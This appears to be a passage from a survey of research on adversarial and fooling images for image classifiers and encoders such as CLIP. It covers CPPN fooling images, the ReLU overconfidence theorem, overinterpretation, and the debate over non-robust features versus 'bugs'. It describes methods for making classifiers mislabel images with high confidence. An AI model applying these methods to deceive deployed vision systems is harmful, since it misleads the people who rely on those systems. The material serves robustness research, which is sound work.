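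Random static also produces only some of the labels. In the tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of its false positives "frog" and none of them "airplane", "ship" or "horse". To get a particular label, they added one gradient step to the static. This worked every time for frogs and trucks, 24.7% of the time for airplanes and 75.3% of the time on average. Finding a fooling image for a chosen label therefore takes only a little calculation when there are ten labels.

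### What the patterns contain

Once people know the label of a CPPN pattern, they can often see a connection between the two. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, "baseball" has red stitching on white, and "remote control" has a grid of buttons. On MNIST, the patterns labelled 1 tend to have vertical bars. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the search, which only requires an image to contain something that distinguishes its label from the others. The image can leave out everything else that a real example would have.

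Many of the patterns repeat one element. The formulas tend to produce repetition, so the researchers removed some of the copies by hand to see whether they affected AlexNet's confidence. It fell slightly in many images, so the extra copies add evidence for the label. The researchers concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized parts rather than the overall structure of objects. A classifier that had learned the structure of a remote control should lose confidence when an image has many more rows of buttons than a real remote.

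The search was less successful at producing images that the network confidently labelled as dogs or cats. These animals fill most of the labels numbered 157 to 286, and their median confidences were clearly lower than those of other labels. One explanation Nguyen and colleagues offer is that ImageNet has an unusually large number of dog and cat photographs, so the network may have overfitted less on them. If so, more training data would make the network harder to fool on other labels too.

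The other explanation is that softmax makes classes compete for probability. A pattern that looks like fur raises the scores of many breeds at once, and if it raises ten of them equally, none can get more than 10%. To reach high confidence, the search would have to find a pattern that raises the score for Japanese spaniel but not for Blenheim spaniel. In that case the low figures partly reflect how finely ImageNet divides up dogs, and the probabilities of all the dog breeds might still add up to nearly 100%.

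### Why the confidence is so high

Softmax has no outcome for "none of these", so even static gets a label, but that doesn't explain why one label gets nearly all the probability. To test how much softmax contributes, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it in their MNIST network with ten separate outputs. Each gave its own probability for one digit, so all ten could be close to zero. The change only partly solved the problem. The error rate on random static fell from 98.35% to 68%, and the average confidence in the remaining errors was still 87.9%.

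The size of the scores also helps explain why classifiers label static as digits. In a linear classifier, a score grows in proportion to the length of the input, and static has a large length. The MNIST static had an L2 length of about √784 = 28, compared with 10 for a digit made of 100 white pixels on black. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers also made errors on 59.8% of the static. An RBF network, whose scores fall with distance from stored examples, made no errors on it.

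Hein and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about ReLU networks. Take almost any input x and multiply all its values by a factor α. For any δ > 0, however small, there is an α and a label k for which

confidence in k at αx ≥ 1 − δ,

and as α grows further, the confidence approaches 100%.

The proof rests on the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. The number of pieces, or regions, is finite, and within each one every score is a weighted sum plus a constant. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. As α increases, the input moves outwards along a straight line, and once it has left a region it can't return. Since the number of regions is finite, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. There, the score of label i is

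α(vᵢ·x) + aᵢ,

where vᵢ is the label's list of weights in that region and aᵢ its constant. The label with the largest vᵢ·x pulls ahead of the others by a gap that grows with α. With two labels, equal constants and a difference of 0.5 between the slopes, the leading label has 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

The theorem requires that no two labels have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. "Almost any" excludes inputs for which two labels tie for the largest slope. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only makes the required α larger.

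An image cannot be scaled up forever, because its pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A pixel at 0.5 can at most double. The theorem guarantees certainty only when inputs can grow without limit, and the paper notes that it does not directly apply to images. To test how much the limit helps, the researchers scaled up uniform noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then cut every value above 1 back to 1. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. On both image sets, more than 98% of the resulting images still got over 95% confidence. The CIFAR-10 images no longer look like ordinary static, since a factor of 8.1 turns about two thirds of the pixels pure white. The test covered small images with at most 100 labels, so it doesn't show that the method works on ImageNet.

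Nguyen and colleagues had already suggested this explanation less formally. Their networks estimate how probable each label is for a given image, but not how probable the image itself is. Training only has to separate the labels, so the region of possible images labelled "lion" can be far larger than the part containing photographs of lions. Nguyen and colleagues expected a generative model, which also estimates the probability of the image, to give less weight to labels on improbable images. Hein and colleagues were less hopeful, because later studies had found that such models can rate unfamiliar images as probable.

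### Training on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues found that an MNIST network could still be fooled after it was retrained with fooling images under their own label. They first added 6,000 CPPN images as an eleventh label, then repeatedly evolved new images against the retrained network and added 1,000 of them to the training set. Median confidence in the new images fell as low as 72.52% in one round but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth network, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of its training set.

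On ImageNet, one round of retraining was enough to lower the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. This worked only after the researchers added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary label has. They suspect that CPPN patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images under the new label, although it had never seen any like them. It had therefore learned to recognise the style of CPPN pictures, which is little evidence of how it would respond to fooling images made in other ways.

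Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their confidence evenly over all labels when the input was noise. In a second version, they first altered each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel value, in the direction that raised the network's confidence most. For CIFAR-10, the average confidences were:

| Training | Blurred noise | Noise altered to raise confidence | CIFAR-100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
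| Ordinary | 82.5% | 100.0% | 76.4% |
| With added noise | 10.0% | 98.5% | 76.1% |
| With added, altered noise | 10.0% | 11.2% | 76.4% |

With ten labels, an even split gives each label 10% confidence. Training on plain noise solved the problem only for plain noise, and a search among slightly altered versions still found images that the network labelled with high confidence. Including that search in the training removed most of this weakness without raising the error on ordinary test pictures. Neither training method changed the response to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs from other categories, so a network can learn to reject noise and still give confident labels to kinds of object it was not trained on.

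### Photographs reduced to a few pixels

Fooling images are artificial, but Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for similar behaviour in real photographs. They started with a photograph that a network labelled confidently and hid one pixel at a time by replacing it with the average value. At each step they chose the pixel whose replacement lowered the confidence least. They then restored pixels, starting with the last ones hidden, until the confidence rose above a set threshold. The result is a small set of unaltered pixels that is enough for a confident label.

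On CIFAR-10, three networks needed only 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels on average, or about 25 out of 1,024, to reach 99% confidence. Given only 5% of the pixels in each test picture, ResNet18 still labelled 94.8% of the pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for whole pictures, and its average confidence rose slightly. When the 5% was chosen at random, its accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing.

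Four people labelled 100 of the reduced pictures. They got 19.2% right when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when shown 30%, and 68.2% when shown half. Accuracy on whole pictures is about 94%. The researchers think colour explains why people did better than chance with the fewest pixels, because blue pixels suggest sky and therefore an airplane, a ship or a bird.

ImageNet pictures were too large for this procedure, which would have needed about 4 billion runs of the network per picture. Carter and colleagues instead used the gradient to rank the pixels and hid 100 at a time. The Inception v3 network needed 9.1% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. These pixels often lay outside the object and along the borders of the picture. For a pizza, they came from the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they came from the sky.

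The method finds pixels that are sufficient for the label, not ones that are necessary, so the network may still use the pizza when given the whole photograph. The search method may also partly explain why the pixels are concentrated at the borders. On CIFAR-10, the gradient method's pixels also clustered at the edges, while the slower method gave a different map.

Carter and colleagues blame the data more than the networks. They trained new networks on the reduced pictures alone, and these networks labelled reduced test pictures almost as well as ordinary networks label whole ones. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy with 10% of the pixels and 77.2% with all of them. The sparse pixels must therefore contain patterns that hold across the whole image set, and a network that uses them gets good test scores. In MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter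 calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem". The article suggests photographing objects in more controlled settings, against backgrounds unrelated to the label.

One of their own results weakens this argument. A ResNet20 trained on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 had selected reached 94.9% on CIFAR-10, but a ResNet20 trained on whole pictures reached only 92.5%. Part of a picture can't contain more evidence than all of it, so the choice of pixels probably reveals some of the ResNet18's own answer. Randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem. Networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached 50% to 54% on CIFAR-10, and Inception v3 trained on a random 10% reached 64.5% on ImageNet. So scattered pixels carry a lot of information about the label, but less than the main figures suggest. Carter and colleagues tested people only on selected pixels, so it is unclear how well people would do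 with random ones.

The photographs contain many patterns that are each sufficient for a label, and networks trained on the same photographs come to depend on different ones. Another ResNet18, trained on the same whole pictures from a different random start, labelled only 25.8% of the first one's reduced pictures correctly. Averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident label, as did hiding random pixels during training and testing, but neither removed the effect.

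### Newer classifiers and image encoders

*SPOOF* (2025) replaces the evolving population with a single image. A program changes this image step by step, keeping only the changes that raise the classifier's confidence. Several classifiers confidently label the resulting images even though they have very few active pixels, so fooling a classifier does not require rich patterns like those from CPPNs.

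*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reverses the usual attack by altering pictures heavily without changing the classifier's answer. On ImageNet pictures with the strongest changes, the ResNet-152 network stayed at 100% accuracy, while CLIP, a separate network that matches images with captions, fell to 33% (guessing would give 10%). CLIP scored 61% on pictures with random noise of the same strength, so the changes removed more recognisable content than noise did.

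CLIP stands in for human viewers in that test, but it has a similar weakness. It is an encoder that turns images and captions into lists of numbers and compares them. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a search that changed a few hundred values in a blank image until CLIP matched it with a chosen caption. The search altered less than 0.3% of the values on average, and the resulting image often matched the caption more closely than a real reference picture did. The search also worked on DINOv3, an encoder with no text component, so training on captions can't be the cause.

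*FoCLIP* (2025) describes images optimised to match a chosen text in CLIP while still looking good to people. Converting them to greyscale lowered their match scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the original images. Much of the optimised images' match therefore depended on colour. A detector based on this difference was 91% accurate.

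## Features that predict the label but that people cannot see

A weighted sum can turn many tiny changes into a large one, but this does not explain why a trained classifier would give weight to patterns too faint for people to see. Tanay and Griffin suspected overfitting. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that faint patterns help predict the label in both training images and new photographs, so training rewards their use. On this account, an attacker who makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon reverses evidence that correctly indicated a panda in the original photograph. Fixing the faults of one network would not end the problem, because the patterns are in the photographs.

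The main evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from classifiers trained on images whose labels looked wrong to people. These classifiers labelled ordinary images far better than chance.

### Definitions

The definitions assume two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature f(x) of an image x so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

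E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E stands for the average over images and their labels. The average is positive when the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where the minimum covers all changes within the perturbation budget. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but its average under attack is negative. Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.3. If the attacker can lower y·f(x) by 0.1 on every image, the average falls to 0.2 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the average becomes −0.2, and the feature now points to the wrong label more than to the right one.

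The formulas relate to human vision only through the budget, which researchers set small enough that people see no change in an image's content. If a change within that budget reverses a quantity, people can't be using that quantity to recognise the object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, leaves open why people fail to recognise these features. The cause could be limited eyesight, or an inability to grasp patterns that spread over the whole image.

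Since ordinary training rewards only prediction, it treats a robust and a non-robust feature of equal usefulness alike.

### Ten thousand faint cues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which a classifier does best by relying on faint cues. Each example has one strong cue, standing for something a person would notice, which equals the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases and the opposite value in the rest. Suppose each example also has 10,000 faint cues. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of only 0.03 times the label.

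A single faint cue has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 still has a mean of 0.03, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average makes far fewer mistakes than one that uses only the strong cue.

If an attacker shifts every faint cue by 0.06 against the label, the average has a mean of −0.03 and the same standard deviation of 0.01, so it is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The shift is tiny compared with each cue's ordinary variation of 1.

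The attack still works when the strong cue is added back. The most accurate way to combine the cues is to add their log-odds. The strong cue contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and the faint cues together contribute 2 × 0.03 × 300 = 18 on average. The attack changes the faint cues' contribution to about −18, and the strong cue's 2.9 is too small to offset it.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier that is wrong on a share δ of ordinary examples in this task has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore get at most 19% of attacked examples right, and one with 96% can get at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong cue gets 95% of both ordinary and attacked examples right. More training data does not change the limit, but the limit holds only because the task has no cue that is both robust and almost always right.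 Photographs may well contain such cues.

A classifier that ignores the faint cues loses almost five points of accuracy. In the panda and gibbon example of a tilted boundary, by contrast, a classifier could ignore the direction b without losing accuracy, because b carried no information about the label.

A single faint cue can have the same effect if it hardly varies. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that follow bell curves with equal spread. If the cues vary independently, the best classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance. If a visible cue has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and a faint one has mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.005, their weights are 4 and 800. The typical score is then 4 × 1 + 800 × 0.02 = 20, and lowering the faint cue by 0.04 reduces the score by 32, to −12. The boundary is strongly tilted, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but here the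 tilt makes the classifier more accurate on new examples.

Tsipras and colleagues compared the theory with real images by training linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave weight only to the more strongly related ones. When they restricted ordinary training to the strongly related pixels, the resulting classifier was fairly robust. Adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

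### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the perturbations that fool a deep network contain useful features. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, on the original training images.
2. Choose a new label for each training image.
3. Alter the image by projected gradient descent, within a small budget, so that the classifier gives it the new label.
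4. Train another classifier from scratch on the altered images, with the new labels as the correct answers.
5. Test this classifier on untouched test images with their true labels.

An altered picture of a bird might be labeled "cat", although it still looks like a bird. In one version of the experiment, the researchers picked each new label at random. In another, they always replaced a label with the next one on the list, so all birds became "cat" and all deer became "dog".

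The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a restricted ImageNet with nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the restricted ImageNet. Spread evenly over all pixel values, either budget changes each value by about two brightness steps out of 255. The table gives the accuracy on untouched test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
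|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed swaps | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for the restricted ImageNet is harder to judge because its groups are unequal in size. Dogs make up 118 of its 203 original labels, so always answering "dog" would score roughly 58% if each label has about the same number of pictures. But the altered training sets don't encourage that answer, because random relabelling makes all nine labels equally common and fixed swaps give the dog pictures a different label.

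The classifiers also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images that other researchers collected to check for overfitting to the usual test set. They scored 55% after training on random labels and 44% after training on fixed swaps.

Overfitting alone does not easily explain these results. If the original network had learned only patterns that occurred in its training images by chance, training a new network on perturbations that exploit those patterns would not help it classify new photographs. But the new network did learn something that applies to new photographs, and the small perturbations were the only things in its training images that matched the labels.

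### Why fixed swaps are the stronger test

When the labels are random, the visible content of the images does not help the new classifier predict them. However, a perturbation can still add a trace of a visible feature. For example, an image altered towards "airplane" may become very slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. With no better clue in the training set, the classifier could learn to use blue, which would also help it classify unaltered images. Its accuracy would then come partly from a robust feature.

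Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate the difference between random labels and fixed swaps with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by 0.1. Under random labels, the feature starts uncorrelated with the new label, and the attack raises the correlation to 0.1. Under fixed swaps, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", so the correlation starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9. A classifier that learns this feature from the swapped images will label unaltered cats as dogs. Visible features therefore lower its accuracy on the true labels, so an accuracy of 43.7% must come from features that the perturbation reversed.

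Ilyas and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 classifiers against the swapped labels, counting "cat" as correct for an unaltered image of a bird. This measures how much a classifier had learned to use visible content. As a control, they repeated the procedure with perturbations generated using an adversarially trained network.

| Network used to alter the images | Random labels, scored on true labels | Fixed swaps, scored on true labels | Fixed swaps, scored on swapped labels |
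|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from an ordinary network, the new classifier relied more on the faint features than on the visible birds and deer. An adversarially trained network usually gives the same output when an image changes within the allowed limit, so its perturbations reverse few useful features. A new classifier trained on those perturbed images learned to associate the visible content with the swapped labels.

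Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated how much accuracy visible features could account for. He took the ten weighted sums, one for each CIFAR-10 label, from a linear classifier trained to resist attacks, and used only these to train a linear model on the relabelled images. On the CIFAR-10 test set, this model scored 23.5% "out of 88%" for random labels and 6.81% "out of 44%" for fixed swaps. The 88% matches the 87.9% that Ilyas and colleagues report for Restricted ImageNet, but their CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3% seems the right comparison for a CIFAR-10 test.

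Guessing gets 10%, so Goh's 23.5% is clear evidence that robust features leak into the random-label set. It is also a lower bound, because a deep network could extract more from those features than a linear model can. The control with the adversarially trained network fits this finding, since it also scored well above chance, at 25.2%. Goh found no leakage for fixed swaps, and he thinks it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy there. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the concern is valid and say they designed the fixed swaps partly to address it.

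### Copying the old network

Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that the new classifier may be learning from the old one rather than from features of the photographs. He showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even on unperturbed images, if the labels are an earlier network's mistakes. Suppose the earlier network labels a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new network trained on this mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true of real frog pictures.

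Engstrom and colleagues largely accept the description. They reply that a new network with a different design can't be copying the old network's weights, so it must be copying the features that the old network uses. Those features would help on new photographs only if they predicted the label there. This is a convincing argument that the features are useful, but it also means that the experiment covers only features that some network has already found, and that the perturbations present them to the new network in a concentrated form.

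### A problem with the definition

Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), looks for such features in a simple case, linear features that separate CIFAR-10 trucks from frogs. For a linear feature, usefulness under attack splits into two parts:

usefulness under attack = ordinary usefulness − ε × sensitivity.

Sensitivity is how far the feature moves per unit of permitted change to the image. Goh broke the images down into basic patterns and plotted the usefulness and sensitivity of each. Patterns of fine detail were less robust and less useful, and no single pattern was both non-robust and very useful. He obtained a useful non-robust feature by adding up many non-robust patterns that were each nearly useless, much like the 10,000 faint cues.

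He then constructed a useful non-robust feature that exposes a flaw in the definition. It mixes a robust feature r with a fragile and useless one s, as in f = 0.6r + 0.8s. If r matches the label perfectly and moves by at most 0.1 under attack, while s is unrelated to the label but can move by 5, then f has a usefulness of 0.6, which falls to 0.6 − 0.06 − 4 = −3.46 under attack. So f counts as a useful non-robust feature, although all its information about the label comes from r, which people can see.

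Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raises a stronger objection to the definition. He argues that under it, every set of images has non-robust features, and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all real images. The definition therefore can't reveal anything about the images themselves.

Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits mixtures, but point out that mixtures cannot explain the result of their experiment with fixed swaps. If the features were mixtures, the perturbation would reverse only s, the useless part, while r stayed tied to the original content and hence to the wrong label. A classifier trained on such images would fail on the test set, and theirs did not. The evidence for useful non-robust features is therefore better than their formal definition, and Goh considers finding a definition that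 excludes mixtures an open problem.

### Transfer between networks

Non-robust features would also explain transfer, the tendency of an image made to fool one classifier to fool others too. If networks use faint features because those features predict the label, networks trained on similar photographs should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them should fool all of those networks. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a perturbation that shifts every faint cue against the label fools any accurate classifier, because all accurate classifiers must use those cues.

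Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on five network designs. They trained each design on the CIFAR-10 images with fixed swaps, which they had made with a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on untouched images. High accuracy indicates that a design readily learns the features the ResNet-50 uses. They also trained each design on ordinary images and counted how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. Designs that had learned more from the swapped images were fooled more often. This was also true when they counted only cases in which the design gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

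This is only a correlation, and it covers only five designs. Designs that resemble a ResNet-50 could do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to the photographs. Perturbations made *not* to transfer provide a better test.

### Perturbations without useful features

Nakkiran made such perturbations. He trained one ResNet18 as the target and ten more from different random starts. An ordinary attack changes the image x, whose correct label is y, so that the target network f gives it the wrong label t. Nakkiran also required the ten other networks to keep the correct label. At each step he moved the pixels against

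∇L(f, x, t) + the average of ∇L(fᵢ, x, y),

where L is the loss and fᵢ is one of the ten. The first term makes the target network more confident in the wrong label, and the second keeps the others confident in the right one. He hoped in this way to remove whatever the networks have in common and leave only the quirks of the target.

He then counted how often the images fooled a newly trained network that had played no part in making them. He also repeated the experiment with fixed swaps. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for L∞ and 2.5 for L2, the results were:

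| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Retraining, scored on true labels | Retraining, scored on swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target classifier almost as often as ordinary ones, but they hardly ever transferred to other classifiers and contained almost nothing from which a new classifier could learn the true labels. Classifiers trained on the perturbed images instead learned to associate the visible content with the swapped labels. Nakkiran concludes that adversarial examples can also be "bugs", faults of a classifier that do not reflect any property of the images.

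In the rows for ordinary attacks with the L∞ budget, the retrained classifier did better on the swapped labels than on the true ones, so it relied more on visible content than on faint features. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse, with 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the swapped ones, but they used a much smaller L2 budget and a different network. Classifiers learned something from faint features in both experiments, but whether they relied more on faint or visible features depended on the set-up.

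Nakkiran also constructed a task with no useful faint features. The pictures are the size of CIFAR-10 images and are all black (−1) or all white (+1), apart from random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel value. One label in ten is wrong. A classifier that averages the pixels would still classify the pictures correctly after any change of up to 0.9 per pixel value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including most of the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel value, little more than one brightness step, was then enough to switch the network's label for almost every test picture.

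Training for only one pass through the images produced a robust classifier. The network apparently learns the sensible rule early, then bends its decision boundary sharply to fit the wrong labels. The effect depends on both the noise and the wrong labels, because the noise gives each image accidental details that the network can use to memorise it. This is the kind of overfitting that Tanay and Griffin had in mind.

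Engstrom and colleagues reply that some adversarial examples are bugs and others come from useful features. They had asked whether all of them are bugs, meaning faults in classifiers that better training methods might eventually remove, and their experiments show that some are not. The existence of bugs does not affect that conclusion. They write that they never meant to claim bugs are impossible, and they thank Nakkiran for pointing out the likely misunderstanding. They also count his result as support for their account of transfer. His perturbations fit the existing trend in their plot of learning against transfer, because the perturbed images almost never transfer and classifiers learn almost nothing from them.

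Nakkiran concluded that both kinds of adversarial example exist, so the two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. They did not settle how often an ordinary attack produces each kind.

### Telling the two kinds apart

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how much an adversarial change to an image affects networks other than the one attacked. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design but different random starts. They ran the original and altered images through these four, averaged the four networks' probabilities for each image, and calculated the distance between the two averages. They then divided that distance by the typical distance between ordinary images with the same two labels. A score near 1 means that the alteration shifts the other networks' probabilities about as much as a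 real change of object would. Crawford and colleagues call an altered image an adversarial bug if its score is near 0, which means that the change has little effect on the other networks.

For an ordinary ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10 was 64.3% at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very weak attacks therefore mostly exploit quirks of a single network, and stronger ones mostly reverse features that several networks share. These percentages exclude failed attacks, which were the majority at 1/255, where the network still labelled 66.5% of the images correctly.

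The researchers checked the score in two ways. First, they repeated the relabelling experiment. Ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed swaps, but perturbations made by Nakkiran's method gave only 11.3% and 7.8%. Second, they applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the images made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label. A perturbation that stops working after such changes is unlikely to be a stable feature of birds or deer.

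A training method can remove many bugs but leave the classifier just as dependent on non-robust features. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average L2 change needed to reverse shared features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training increased that average to 1.61.

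The score rests on the assumption that whatever fools several networks comes from the photographs. Networks of the same design might share quirks of that design, and the score would count these as features of the photographs. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds, so the cut-off at 0.10 is a matter of convenience.

### Removing the faint features from the images

If classifiers are fragile because of features in the training images, ordinary training on images without those features should produce a robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues built such a "robustified" training set for CIFAR-10. They trained a network adversarially to make it robust and recorded its features, the values in its second-to-last layer from which it computes its scores. For each training image, they chose a second training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until its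 feature values matched those of the first. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Features that the robust network does not use should stay as they were in the second image, where they are unrelated to that label.

They then trained a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way. For comparison, they used the same method to build another set of images from an ordinary network. The table shows accuracy on the original test images, with and without an attack.

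| Training | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images built from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing the images but not the training method raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, so ordinary training does not make classifiers fragile on every set of images. The images built from an ordinary network mostly looked like their random starting pictures, so they seemed mislabelled to people. A classifier trained on them still reached 87.68% accuracy, which is further evidence that networks can learn from content that people can't see.

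The classifier trained on robustified images is still much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Ilyas and colleagues trace part of the gap to differences between the artificial images and real ones. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with L∞ attacks and found an even larger gap. With perturbations of up to 8/255, their classifier got 2.0% of the images right, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

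One possible explanation for the gap was that robustifying images removes non-robust features but doesn't protect against bugs. Crawford and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10, so bugs can't explain most of the gap. They then used the new classifier to build another training set by the same method. Its images resembled their starting pictures, as they do when the method uses an ordinary network. The classifier had apparently gone back to using non-robust features, even though the researchers had built its training set to exclude them.

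Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, and that an ordinary network trained on robustified images can learn these parts separately. If so, the available features depend on both the images and how a network processes them. This weakens the idea that fragility is a property of the data, and Engstrom and colleagues had already denied that the data was the only cause. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes a related objection from 2023 that non-robust features are useful only to networks trained on labelled examples.

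### Medical images

The original experiments used small pictures and photographs of everyday objects and animals. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical tasks, whose images included tissue samples, X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound. For each task, they trained a convolutional network and altered the images it labelled correctly to push its predictions towards random labels, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. They then trained a new network on the altered images with their new labels. They report balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight however many images it has.

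The new networks did better than chance on all five tasks. They reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gets 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays where guessing gets 50%. The training images would have looked unchanged but mislabelled to a specialist.

Because the new labels were random, Goh's objection applies, and some of this accuracy may come from leaked visible features. The objection is weaker for PneumoniaMNIST if the new label always differed from the true one, because with only two labels that is a fixed swap.

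Mouton and colleagues trained networks adversarially to see what a classifier loses when it relies mainly on robust features. They tested the networks on ordinary images and on images with artificial defects such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression.

| Task | Training | Ordinary images | Images with defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue) | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST (tissue) | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
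| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It improved accuracy on images with defects in every task except PneumoniaMNIST. Under a strong attack, the ordinary networks classified almost no images correctly, while the adversarially trained ones classified between 57% and 74% correctly.

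The losses on ordinary images fit the idea that non-robust features carry real information, but they don't measure it exactly, because adversarial training is also harder to do well. The defects were artificial, and none of the networks had trained on images with such defects. Training on them might have narrowed the difference. The images were also only 32 × 32 pixels, far smaller than the scans that doctors use. Within these limits, the study points to a practical problem, because a hospital that changes its scanner or compresses its files may disturb the same faint features that an attacker would.

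*Natural Jammers* examines whether non-robust features can mislead a classifier even on unaltered images. It identifies a set of ordinary test images on which robust classifiers do better than standard ones. Any two classifiers will differ on some images, so finding such a set does not by itself prove that non-robust features caused the standard classifiers' errors.

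## What happens inside the network, and what it means for explaining its decisions

Ilyas and colleagues explain why a classifier learns faint patterns, but not how a network stores them. Some researchers suspect that the way networks store features makes them fragile. They think a network packs so many features into so little space that the features overlap, and that an attacker can use the overlap to turn many tiny changes into a large one.

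### Features that share space

Each layer of a network passes on a list of numbers, called activations, and the length of the list is the layer's dimension. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of possible activations, and that a layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. If all the directions are perpendicular, later layers can read each feature without interference from the others, but a space of 20 dimensions has room for only 20 perpendicular directions.

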